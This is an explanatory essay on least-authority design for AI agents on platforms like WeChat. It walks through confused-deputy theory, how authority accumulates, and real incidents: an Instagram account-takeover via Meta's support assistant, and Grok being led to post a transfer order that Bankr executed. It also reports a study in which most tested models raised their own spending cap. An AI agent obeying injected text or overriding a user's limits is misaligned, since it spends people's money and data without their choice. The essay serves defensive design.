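# Least-authority design for AI agents on all-in-one platforms

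## What is least authority, and why do agents on all-in-one platforms test it?

Least authority is the computer security rule that a program should hold only the authority its present task needs. Ordinary software routinely breaks this rule. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game to a file the player picks. On the operating systems of the day, it ran with all of the player's authority, so a malicious copy could search the player's email and sell the contents without breaking any of the system's rules.

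The problem is more serious with AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it proposes, and some agents now run on platforms that already hold people's conversations, accounts and money. Unlike a Solitaire game, an agent with too much authority is dangerous even when its makers are honest and careful, because anyone who can get the model to read their text may be able to influence what the agent does.

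### The platform, the agent and Ana's bill

An all-in-one platform joins messaging, identity, payments and third-party services under one account. Phone-based ones are called super-apps, and the standard example is WeChat, from the Chinese company Tencent. WeChat and Weixin, its version for mainland China, had a combined 1.449 billion monthly active accounts on 30 September 2026, according to the Tencent figures in Yicai's *腾讯微信及WeChat合并月活账户数同比增长2%* (2026).

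Many of WeChat's services, from shops to games, run as mini-programs, small third-party apps that open inside WeChat and use its accounts, data and payments. *SoK* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of super-app security, compares this arrangement to an operating system. A developer submits a package of web code, WeChat vets it, and the package then calls functions that WeChat provides, such as those that return the user's account information, get the phone's location or start a payment. Android and Chrome also control programs' access to a user's resources, but people can use apps and extensions on them without registering an account. WeChat requires an account and keeps data such as phone numbers and addresses on its own servers. One company therefore knows who the user is, carries their conversations and handles their payments.

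Tencent has added an agent, Xiaowei, which had passed 30 million daily users by November 2026 (TMTPost, *腾讯刘炽平谈“小微”*, 2026). Meta's apps and the large office suites combine many of the same functions and have their own agents.

The model inside an agent produces only text, which changes nothing outside the model until the surrounding software acts on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. The software gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. The software executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next call.

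Suppose Ana's electricity company sends her a bill for $84.20 through her platform's messages, and she asks the platform's agent to pay it. The agent searches her messages, finds the bill, and calls the payment tool with the company as payee and 84.20 as the amount. The task requires only the authority to read one message and make one payment of a fixed sum to one payee. If the platform has connected the agent to Ana's whole inbox and wallet, the agent can read every conversation she has had and pay anyone she could pay.

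A program usually shows that it may act for Ana by attaching an access token to its requests. The token is a string issued by the service, and the program uses it in place of her password. Tokens help people avoid worse habits, such as sharing logins. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an identity-standards body, when only a file's owner can change its access list, a colleague who needs to pass the access on and cannot reach the owner tends to share a login instead.

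OAuth is the common standard for obtaining tokens. The service asks Ana to approve a program's request, then issues the program a token with one or more scopes, which are labels for kinds of access such as "read messages" or "make payments". A scope normally describes a kind of action but not the occasion for it, so a token with a general payments scope allows a payment of $8,000 to somebody else as well as $84.20 to the electricity company. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's essay on agents, argues that OAuth can settle whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular operation, triggered by a particular piece of text, should reach a particular resource. This fairly describes broad scopes but not OAuth in general, since a service may define its scopes as narrowly as it likes.

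### Why a model cannot keep instructions apart from data

To find the bill, Ana's agent has to read messages that other people wrote to her. Those messages could contain a prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The name dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a value into a web form and the site's database runs part of it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the resemblance misleads people who know web security well.

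Databases can prevent this kind of attack with parameterized queries. The developer fixes the command in advance and supplies the user's values separately, and the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the developer's instructions, Ana's request and the text of her messages as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, unrelated to access tokens), and computes which token is likely to come next. Developers can mark the untrusted text and train the model to give it less weight than the instructions. Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but neither makes it impossible for a message to act as an instruction, because the marks are only more tokens in the same sequence and the training only shifts probabilities.

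David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He presents this as a judgment about how present models work, not a proof. Anyone designing a payment agent needs only the weaker claim that injection sometimes succeeds. If a model obeys a stranger's text one time in a thousand, a stranger can send a thousand messages, so something outside the model has to limit the damage from the one that succeeds.

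### Two principles from 1975

The principles for setting such limits date back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for computers that several people share. Two of them apply directly to Ana's agent.

Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges that will complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder, who compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know", had accidents in mind at least as much as attacks. A program with fewer privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

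Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They offered all eight of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves careful review.

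Agents make both harder to apply. Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to the tool call, arguing that software should decide on each action as it comes up instead of trusting a broad credential from the start of the session. The payment tool would then check the payee and the amount as well as the token. Those checks are ordinary engineering, but it is harder to identify whose instruction led to the call. The software can establish that a payment call came from Ana's agent, but the call alone does not show whether it resulted from Ana's request or from a sentence in someone else's message.

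Least privilege limits a program to the authority its job requires, but the job may not be known in advance. *The Structure of Authority* (2004) points out that nobody can tell how much authority is adequate until someone makes a request. Without that knowledge, a program must have enough authority for anything it might have to do. When Ana first switches on her agent, she has not yet mentioned an electricity bill. The platform can either give the agent enough authority for any errand she may think of, or wait and grant authority for each errand as it comes up.

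Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands that copy a file to show that the access a program needs depends on how it receives its request. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives the program two file names and the program opens the files itself. The user could have typed any names, so the program must be able to open every file that the user can open. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access to nothing else. Because `cp` receives only names, even least authority for it means all of the user's authority over files. An agent that is told "pay my electricity bill" and looks for the payee itself is in the same position as `cp`.

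### Permission and authority

"Privilege" can mean two things, and whether Ana's wallet looks safe depends on which one is meant. Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) calls them permission and authority. A permission is an action that a program may take directly. Authority is everything the program can cause, directly or through other programs and services that respond to it.

Miller gives the example of two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix file `/etc/passwd`, which lists a machine's user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but Bob has permission to talk to Alice, and Alice writes any text Bob requests into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without permission.

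In the agent version of this example, a stranger takes Bob's place, Ana's agent takes Alice's, and Ana's wallet replaces the file. The stranger has permission to send Ana a message but not to pay from her wallet. The agent has permission to read the message and to pay, so the stranger has authority over Ana's money to the extent that the agent acts on what it reads. The platform's record of who may use the wallet is accurate, and it omits the stranger. Miller thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle meant least permission or least authority. He considered the difference enormous, and in this example only least authority covers the stranger.

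Authority is harder to calculate than permission, because it depends on what programs will do as well as on what they may do. Miller's solution was to work with upper bounds. Write EA for the authority that programs will eventually have, as a set of pairs such as "stranger → wallet". The topology-based bound, TA, is what they could have if every program passed on whatever its permissions let it pass on; to calculate it, one needs only a map of who can reach what. The behavior-based bound, BA, also makes use of the known behavior of some programs, for example one that forwards requests to read and drops requests to write. The three sets nest:

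EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If "stranger → wallet" is missing from either bound, it is also missing from EA, and the wallet is safe from that stranger. If a bound includes the pair, the wallet may or may not be safe. TA is easy to calculate but rules out many harmless arrangements, so Miller preferred BA. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these notions, including the bounds.

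BA is hard to apply to an agent because it requires confidence about how a program behaves, and nobody can predict what a language model will do with every possible message. The cautious approach is to assume that the model will pass on anything, and to rely on known behavior only for the conventional software around it. Under that assumption, any agent that can both read strangers' messages and pay without a further check adds "stranger → wallet" to the map.

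### The compiler and the billing file

The classic account of authority being misused in this way is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It is about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Hardy called the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

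Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

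A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had its license and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm.

He then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to want their output there. It could refuse SYSX in particular, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output in it. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for writing output was correct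 until the compiler got its license, and to notice the change, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both the customer, who ran it, and Tymshare, through the license. It "serves two masters", as he put it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was opening a given file for. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. At one point, the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it.

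A confused deputy, like the one in the story, is a program that someone with less authority leads into using its own authority on their behalf. Ambient authority applies to whatever a program does, without the program saying which right it is using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and pictures a world of doors without keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up to it. The home files license worked this way, and so does an access token that the software around a model automatically attaches to every tool call. The model supplies a payee and an amount, and the call uses Ana's authority even though nobody selected it for that payment.

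### From the compiler to the wallet

Most parts of Hardy's story have a counterpart in Ana's case.

| Part | Hardy's compiler | Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model and the software that executes its calls |
| Outsider | A customer who may not write to the billing file | A stranger who may not pay from Ana's wallet |
| What the outsider supplies | A file name | Text in a message |
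| Authority that the outsider borrows | The license, which the compiler had for writing statistics | Payment access, which the agent has for Ana's errands |
| Missing check | Whose authority covers this write? | Who chose this payee and this amount? |

The analogy is loose in how the two systems handle an outsider's text. Hardy's compiler always performed the same operation and treated the file name only as a file name, so the customer could choose only which file to overwrite. If a model takes an outsider's text for an instruction, the outsider can choose the operation too, and might therefore reach any tool the agent holds, including tools that have nothing to do with electricity bills. David C tells designers to expect the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He also holds that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, while a language model is "inherently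 confusable", so designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

The roles also differ. At Tymshare, an outsider ran the program, and the company that had installed it suffered the loss. Here, Ana runs the agent and could lose her own money, while the stranger runs nothing. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content that borrows the authority of the human at the top of the chain. Tymshare's hat-switching call would be of little use against this, because it separated Tymshare's authority from the customer's, and payments to the electricity company and to the stranger would both go out under Ana's. To tell the two payments apart, the software would have to track where the payee and the amount came from.

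Even that knowledge would not be enough, because the bill is also a message from someone other than Ana. The agent must get the payee and amount from the bill without following any instructions in it. If the agent ignored everything outsiders write, it would leave the $84.20 unpaid.

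## How does an agent come to hold payments, identity and communication together?

Ana's agent could search her inbox and pay from her wallet because her platform had connected it to both. Platforms seldom grant an agent this much authority in one decision. They add it in several ways, each convenient and fairly small, and Xiaowei, the agent inside WeChat, combines most of them. Tencent began a limited test of Xiaowei on 20 June 2026 and was still expanding it in stages on 28 October, according to TMTPost's *小微灰度的第130天* (2026). *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the aim as a command layer over the whole app that could eventually handle payments and financial tasks on a spoken or typed instruction.

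### How authority gathers

An agent gets payments, identity and communication together most directly by using a session the user has already signed in to. When Ana signs in to a service, the service treats later requests from her app or browser as hers, so an agent running inside that app or browser has her access without signing in. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) observes that people often give personal agents such as Meta's Muse their email, payment methods and browser sessions together, and a browser may be signed in to dozens of services. Users open WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, with a swipe from the app's main screen, where they are already signed in. A platform can still give an agent less access than the session allows. When 胡 tested Xiaowei for the Chinese outlet Caijing, it drafted comments for a video but could not post them (*微信AI助手“小微”来了*, 2026).

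The platform's identity system extends that session to other companies' services. A shop on the open web would usually ask Ana to create an account, but a mini-program inside WeChat calls a login function and receives an identifier for her from the platform. CloudBase (2026), Tencent's cloud service for mini-program developers, advertises that it automatically supplies this identifier to the functions an agent can call, so developers need not handle logins. This saves Ana typing, but it also removes the sign-in page, where she might have stopped to ask whether she wanted to deal with that company.

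To use a service outside the platform, an agent needs a connector, a stored link that the user approves once and that usually contains an OAuth token. The user may approve it for a single errand, but the token normally stays valid after that errand is done. If Ana connects her calendar in March to book a dentist's appointment, the agent can still read it in November unless the token has expired or she has removed the connector.

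WeChat is also opening to outside agents. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) reports that it plans to take commands from phone makers' assistants, and its payment service already has a card for other companies' agents. According to TechNode's *WeChat Pay expands AI AgentPay Card to DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw* (2026), once the user has authorized the connection, the agent can recommend a paid service, order it and start the payment in one conversation. The money is kept separate from the user's main account, and the user confirms each payment on a phone. The agent's lasting authority is therefore to request payments, which is much safer than letting it make them on its own.

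An agent without saved payment details has to ask the user for a card number, while one with a wallet attached needs only a confirmation. Jiemian's *微信迎来史上最大更新* (2026), another early test, gives the example of a user who asks Xiaowei for a drink from the tea chain Heytea with specified sugar and ice. Xiaowei places the order through a mini-program, and the user only has to confirm the payment. Users of WorkBuddy, Tencent's desktop agent, set a spending limit and approve each transaction on a phone, according to Caixin's *微信支付打通AI智能体 餐饮团购交易闭环* (2026). When an agent fills in an order, the confirmation may be the user's only chance to notice a mistake, whereas people who fill it in themselves see the shop, items, address and total along the way.

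Memory lets an agent carry data from one task to the next. Xiaowei has an optional memory that retains important parts of past conversations. It also keeps everything in a single conversation, whereas ChatGPT and similar products let people open a separate one for each subject, as the commentator 卫夕指北 noted in *微信6年来最大改版* (2026). An agent without memory can pass text only between the services it uses in a single task, but if it has memory, something it read on Monday could affect a payment on Friday. Users can also ask Xiaowei about the payment, exercise, location and social records that WeChat has accumulated, according to Huxiu's *微信推出AI助手小微 或成为全球用户规模第二的AI助手* (2026), so it can draw on years of a person's history from its first day.

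### How a mini-program becomes a tool

The route with the widest reach is to turn other companies' services into tools that the agent can call. WeChat has more than 4 million mini-programs, according to Crossing the River's *4 Million Mini-Programs, One AI Agent* (2026). On 8 June 2026, Tencent invited the mini-programs' developers to connect them to its agent. The delivery company Meituan, the retailer JD and KFC China were among the first to try this, according to Cheng's *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (2026).

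Developers can use automatic mode, developer mode or both. In automatic mode, WeChat reads the mini-program's source code during review to work out what the program can do, so the developer does no extra work. In developer mode, the developer writes functions for the agent to call and submits them for review.

WeChat's *运行机制*, a page of its developer documentation, follows an order for a latte through developer mode:

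1. The user asks for a latte with less sugar. The request goes to WeChat's servers, where the model loads the description of the coffee shop's functions and chooses the one that creates an order.
2. The user's phone downloads the developer's code and runs that function in an environment separate from the ordinary mini-program. The function obtains the user's identity through WeChat's login and sends the order to the developer's server.
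3. The order details return to the model, which instructs the phone to display them on a card.
4. The user taps to confirm payment. The tap goes back to the model as a message, and the model chooses the payment function.
5. The developer's server prepares the charge, and the phone opens WeChat Pay's checkout.

The model never needs the user's password or card number. It chooses functions and supplies arguments, and WeChat attaches the identity because of where the code is running. This is the same ambient authority that Hardy's compiler had. The login function will identify Ana for any order, whoever caused the model to place it. The sequence also affects privacy, since the developer's server receives the order in the second step, before the user has seen a card or confirmed anything.

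WeChat has since tightened the last part of this sequence. Its *API 支持列表*, an earlier list of the calls open to agent-callable functions, included payments, address selection and message sharing. According to its changelog, WeChat withdrew 20 calls from these functions on 3 July 2026, including those three. A developer who needs one must now put it on a card or send the user to a page of the mini-program, so the model can no longer start the checkout just by choosing a function. WeChat did not withdraw the calls that log the user in, get the user's phone number or read the phone's location. The same update let a function's result name the function to run next, which gives the developer's code, as well as the model, some influence over the sequence.

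Much of this was not yet in use when testers first tried Xiaowei. 卫夕指北 found in June that Xiaowei often operated mini-programs by reading the screen, and that users still had to go into the mini-program for the last step of buying a film ticket. Jiemian found that it handled simple home pages well but needed a lot of human help with travel services whose pages were full of banners and pop-ups. Operating a mini-program through the screen also gives an agent broader access than calling a function. For example, an agent that operates a coffee shop's page can press any button the platform has not put off limits, while a function for creating coffee orders can do nothing else.

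### Who agrees to what

Several parties give their consent before Xiaowei buys a latte.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent call a mini-program | The developer | One mini-program |
| Approve the functions in developer mode | WeChat | One mini-program |
| Accept a privacy policy | The user | One mini-program's use of personal information |
| Turn on memory | The user | Past conversations with the agent |
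| Send a message | The user, on a confirmation card | One message |
| Transfer money to a friend | The user, by typing a password | One transfer |
| Pay for an order | The user, at checkout | One order |

CloudBase's *Create a Text Generation AI Skill* shows that the developer first decides, in the mini-program's administration console, whether to connect the mini-program to WeChat's AI. The developer has a strong reason to connect it. TMTPost quotes a warning that WeChat's AI will neither recommend nor call a mini-program that has not connected. Under an older rule in WeChat's *Privacy Policy Development Guide*, developers must also confirm that the user has read and accepted the privacy policy before the mini-program calls any function that handles personal information.

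Each row covers a single service, a single action or the agent's own records. The table has no row for moving data from one mini-program to another because this never happens as a separate event that somebody could approve. The model reads the result of one call and writes the arguments of the next, which may include anything from that result. Ana could read every policy and check every confirmation card without ever considering whether an agent ordering her lunch should have access to her pharmacy's data.

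### Counting the paths

The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions. Suppose an agent can both read and write in n services, and call it a path when something the agent reads in one service can affect what it writes in another. There are n places to read and, for each of them, n − 1 other places to write, so the number of paths is:

n(n − 1)

An agent with messages, a calendar and a wallet has 6 paths by which it can read in one service and write in another. An agent with ten services has 90. If each service has its own isolated agent, there are none.

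The same agents need only 2n permissions, one to read and one to write in each service, which makes 6 permissions for three services and 20 for ten. A settings page with 20 switches would show all of the ten-service agent's permissions but none of its 90 paths. Each added service also creates more paths than the one before. An eleventh service adds 2 permissions and 20 paths, ten into the new service and ten out of it.

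Removing write access quickly reduces the number of paths. If an agent can read r services and write in w, and b services are in both groups, it has rw − b paths. An agent that can read all ten services but write only in the wallet has 10 × 1 − 1 = 9 paths, a tenth of the original number. It can still lose Ana's money, so the number of paths is a poor measure of how much harm an agent could do.

The count of 90 paths is an upper bound, like the topology-based bound in Miller's thesis. Most of the paths will probably never carry anything harmful, and some are the reason for having an agent. For example, an agent needs a path from messages to wallet to pay the electricity bill. With isolated agents, Ana would have to copy the payee and amount from her messages to her wallet herself.

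Agents that talk to each other add paths between different people's services. WeChat has been testing a feature in which one user's Xiaowei assistant contacts a friend's to arrange a meal or compare schedules, and the users step in for authorization and key decisions, according to TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026). Suppose each friend's agent has three services. If the agents are kept apart, each has 6 paths from one service to another, or 12 in total. If each agent passed on everything the other sent, the six services would form one pool with 6 × 5 = 30 paths. All 18 new paths would run from one person's services to the other's. The users' approvals should block many of these, but only where the designers have recognized a decision as key.

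### From private messages to an outsider

Suppose Ana's sister has messaged her about a diagnosis. Ana asks her agent to reorder groceries, and the agent searches her messages for the shopping list. Ana has given it permission to read her messages and to send order details to the shop. Neither permission looks alarming by itself, but together they let the agent copy the sister's words into an order, where the shop's staff can read them.

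This could happen by mistake, or because an outsider who receives the orders influenced the agent through something it read. The outsider would then be using Ana's authority to read her own conversations, which no shop has. Nothing checks whether text from this conversation may go to this recipient. A confirmation at checkout would come too late to do so, because in WeChat's documented sequence the developer's server already has the order by then.

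Xiaowei avoids much of this danger by limiting what it can read, which also makes it less useful. It cannot search a user's chat history, and it reads a conversation only when the user invokes it there. Ana would have to invoke it in the chat with her sister before it could see the diagnosis. It could also find her electricity bill only if she invoked it in the chat containing the bill. This protection may be weaker if what the agent reads in one chat stays in memory for later tasks.

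### From a stranger's message to the wallet

An attack on the wallet needs no private data. A message that looks like a bill may be enough to let a stranger use Ana's authority to start payments, unless something checks that Ana chose the payee or that the payee appears in a record she trusts, such as her list of past payees.

If the agent can pay without asking, Ana loses the money. If the platform asks for a password, as Xiaowei does for transfers, the stranger can only put a request in front of her. How much this helps depends on what she can see. If the card shows a plausible company name and about the right sum, but not which message those details came from, she has little reason to refuse, because she did ask for a bill to be paid.

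Access to one service can also let an agent undo a limit the user has set on another. Breckenridge and colleagues, at Cornell Tech and Yale, found that nine of the ten models they tested raised their own spending cap in at least one run when given access to both a wallet and the user's email.

### The case for integration

Separating everything would have drawbacks too. Without a shared identity, an outside service that wants to act for Ana may ask for her password, which gives access to her whole account and stays valid until she changes it. On Alipay's mini-program platform, developers must instead get user information through OAuth authorization, according to Alipay's *User information capability*.

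Integration also makes it easier to take access away. If ten companies each hold one of Ana's passwords, she has to change ten passwords, whereas on a platform she could remove all ten companies' access from one page. The operator can also act for all users at once. Alipay reserves the right to withdraw a developer's access permanently for misusing data, and WeChat removed payment calls from the agent-callable functions of every mini-program with one update in July. Neither measure recovers data that a developer has already copied.

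A single operator can impose other protections that small developers neglect. *What WeChat Knows* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's national computer emergency center examined 50 banking apps in 2020 and found that 60 percent did not encrypt the user data they sent. WeChat later began routing mini-programs' web requests through its own function, which let it enforce encryption for all of them.

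The operator is also well placed to notice fraud. Suppose a new account sends the same electricity bill to a thousand people, and forty of them pay it within the hour. A bank would see forty ordinary payments, and a separate messaging company would see the thousand messages but not whether anyone had paid. A platform that runs both services could connect the messages to the payments and freeze the account before more people pay.

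To do this, the operator has to monitor what people do, and WeChat already does so extensively. Wang and colleagues decrypted the traffic that 104 popular mini-programs caused the WeChat app to send to WeChat's servers. They found detailed browsing data, including product names and the user's search terms, in 76.0% of the traces they decrypted. For 40 health-related mini-programs, the figure was 89.7%. Neither users nor developers could opt out. The study predates Xiaowei and does not establish what the agent can read, but it shows how much one company can collect when every service runs through its app.

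These benefits require one operator for accounts and payments, but not one agent that can read and write in every service. Ana's platform could keep a single sign-in, one page for removing access and one fraud team, and still start a new agent for each errand. The agent that pays her electricity bill could then read her messages and pay from her wallet, but could not reach her calendar or her pharmacy.

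## What has gone wrong when agents held platform authority?

Ana's losses are hypothetical, but in 2026 attackers used the authority of real agents to take over Instagram accounts and drain a cryptocurrency wallet. Researchers have also staged attacks on office assistants and browsers without stealing from anyone. To compare these cases, it helps to ask what authority the agent had, whose request triggered it, which check was missing, and what the victims lost.

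### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, partly to help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog's estimate that recovering a valuable account could otherwise take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. People who are locked out cannot prove who they are by signing in, so the assistant had to be able to start a password reset without a sign-in. It had some authority over everybody's account, unlike Ana's agent, which has authority only over hers.

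Attackers asked the system for help with other people's accounts and supplied their own email addresses. The system sent those addresses what the attackers needed to set a new password. Instructions for doing this spread on Telegram on 31 May. That weekend, attackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken several short account names, with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars.

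Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, says the system should have rejected any request for a reset link if the address it received differed from the one on the account. Meta blamed the missing check on a bug "in a separate code path" and maintained that the support tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended".

Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so attackers had more than six weeks. They may have had longer, since journalists at the news site 404 Media, whose report Tangermann cites, saw Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months.

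The total of 20,225 may be somewhat too high. Meta counted 37 users in Nebraska whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It called this an upper bound because some of those users may have been recovering their own accounts. If Meta counted the same way elsewhere, the total is also an upper bound.

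These users temporarily lost control of their accounts. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen. The attackers could have reached direct messages, dates of birth, contact details and "connected accounts and linked services". Access to linked services is particularly serious on an all-in-one platform, where signing in to one service often gives access to others.

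Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, seems to have stopped the attack. Tangermann wrote that the new email address let attackers pass this step too, but Meta's letter contradicts this. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers also told their Telegram audience that the method failed on accounts with a second factor, and they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. The assistant had authority to replace a password but not to supply the second proof, so attackers who used it still could not get into those accounts.

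Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the attacks, canceled the outstanding reset links and made affected users authenticate again. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing account recovery on its other platforms. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* points out that Meta had been expanding its use of AI while laying off thousands of employees, though nothing in the record connects the layoffs to the bug.

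### Was this prompt injection?

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026) that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to the whole account recovery process.

There is good reason to doubt that the attack on Meta's assistant was prompt injection. Injected instructions arrive in data the model reads, but these attackers were the assistant's users. They gave their instructions in the conversation, as users are supposed to, and asked for the kind of help Meta had built the assistant to provide. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have handled the request the same way.

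The Instagram takeovers are a clear case of a confused deputy, and they resemble Hardy's compiler more closely than most attacks on agents do. The attackers gave the support system an email address, much as Hardy's customer gave the compiler a file name, and the system used its own authority to reset a password they had no right to change. In both cases, the program carried out an ordinary operation, but nobody had checked whether the person who supplied the value had the right to have it used that way.

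Commentators on the case disagreed about whether the model was at fault. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as vulnerable to persuasion. If that was the problem, Meta could reduce it by training the model to be more suspicious. By Meta's account, no persuasion was necessary because the software behind the assistant accepted any address. If so, a plain web form with the same bug might have failed the same way.

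The model's suspicion would be a poor safeguard here even if Goldin is right. An owner who has lost access to an old email account and a thief who never had it will make the same request, probably in similar words. The model cannot tell from the conversation which one is asking, but software can check the address on file. That check would also lock out the honest owner, so Meta would still need another proof of identity for people who have lost their email.

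### Grok's wallet and another bot's orders

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people publicly on X. According to Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

The wallet had money in it because, in March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new cryptocurrency token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and the user launched it through Bankr. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) recounts what followed. The wallet began to collect fees from DRB trades, and later that day another user got Grok to hand over about 4 ether of those fees. Bankr announced that it would stop responding to Grok. Within about a week, the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in further fees.

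On 4 May 2026, Bankr sent 3 billion DRB from this wallet to a stranger. Reports of the incident describe three steps:

1. A Bankr Club Membership token, a unique digital item that marks its holder as a member, was in Grok's wallet and widened what the wallet could do through Bankr.
2. The attacker wrote to Grok on X, and Grok's public reply contained a payment instruction addressed to Bankr.
3. Bankr treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and carried out the transfer.

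Accounts differ on the first step of the attack. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave Grok the membership token as a gift, which activated Bankr's full transfer functions. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the attacker found the token already in the wallet, and treats its effect as only part of the explanation. If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider could expand the permissions of someone else's account by sending it a token the owner had not requested. Usually, an attacker who borrows a program's authority can use only the authority the program already has.

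In the third step, Bankr correctly identified the reply as coming from Grok's account. Bankr's rule was that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. This is reasonable for a person's account, because strangers normally can't decide what the person posts. But Grok publicly replies to strangers all day, and their requests influence what it writes, so anyone who could get Grok to write the right sentence could spend its money.

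This is Miller's example of Alice and Bob with one more intermediary. The attacker had permission to write to Grok but not to use the wallet. Grok had permission to post, and Bankr turned certain posts into payments. The difference between permission and authority also applies to Bankr. Its team stated that it neither holds the wallet's keys nor has custody of the funds, yet its software caused a transfer.

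Bankr called the attack a prompt injection that got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. CryptoSlate put more of the blame on the connection between the two bots, because Grok may have been processing a user's text as it normally does. On that reading, the failure was that Bankr acted on a stranger's words in Grok's reply as if the owner had chosen them.

Asking for confirmation, the usual remedy for unintended payments, would have helped little because Bankr would have had to ask whoever controlled the wallet, which in practice was Grok. The wallet needed a rule that did not depend on anyone's judgment at the time, such as a maximum sum or a fixed list of payees. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated support page, lists a default limit of $500 per transaction, far below the value of this transfer, and an optional list of permitted recipients.

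An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok. This simpler rule would have been enough to prevent the theft, but the developers did not carry it over when they rewrote the agent. After the theft, they added a stronger block and pointed users to a setting that stops Bankr from acting on X replies.

Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. 0xDeployer reported that 80 percent of the funds had come back. If the tokens were worth $174,000, one of BeInCrypto's figures, about $35,000 was still missing. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description, called the incident theft, and said the attacker had offered to return the 80 percent only after people found out who he was.

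It is also unclear who bore the loss. Grok has no use for money, and xAI had not claimed the wallet. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists DRB's holders among those harmed. The attacker reportedly sold the tokens soon after the transfer, and a sale that large could have lowered the price for other holders.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

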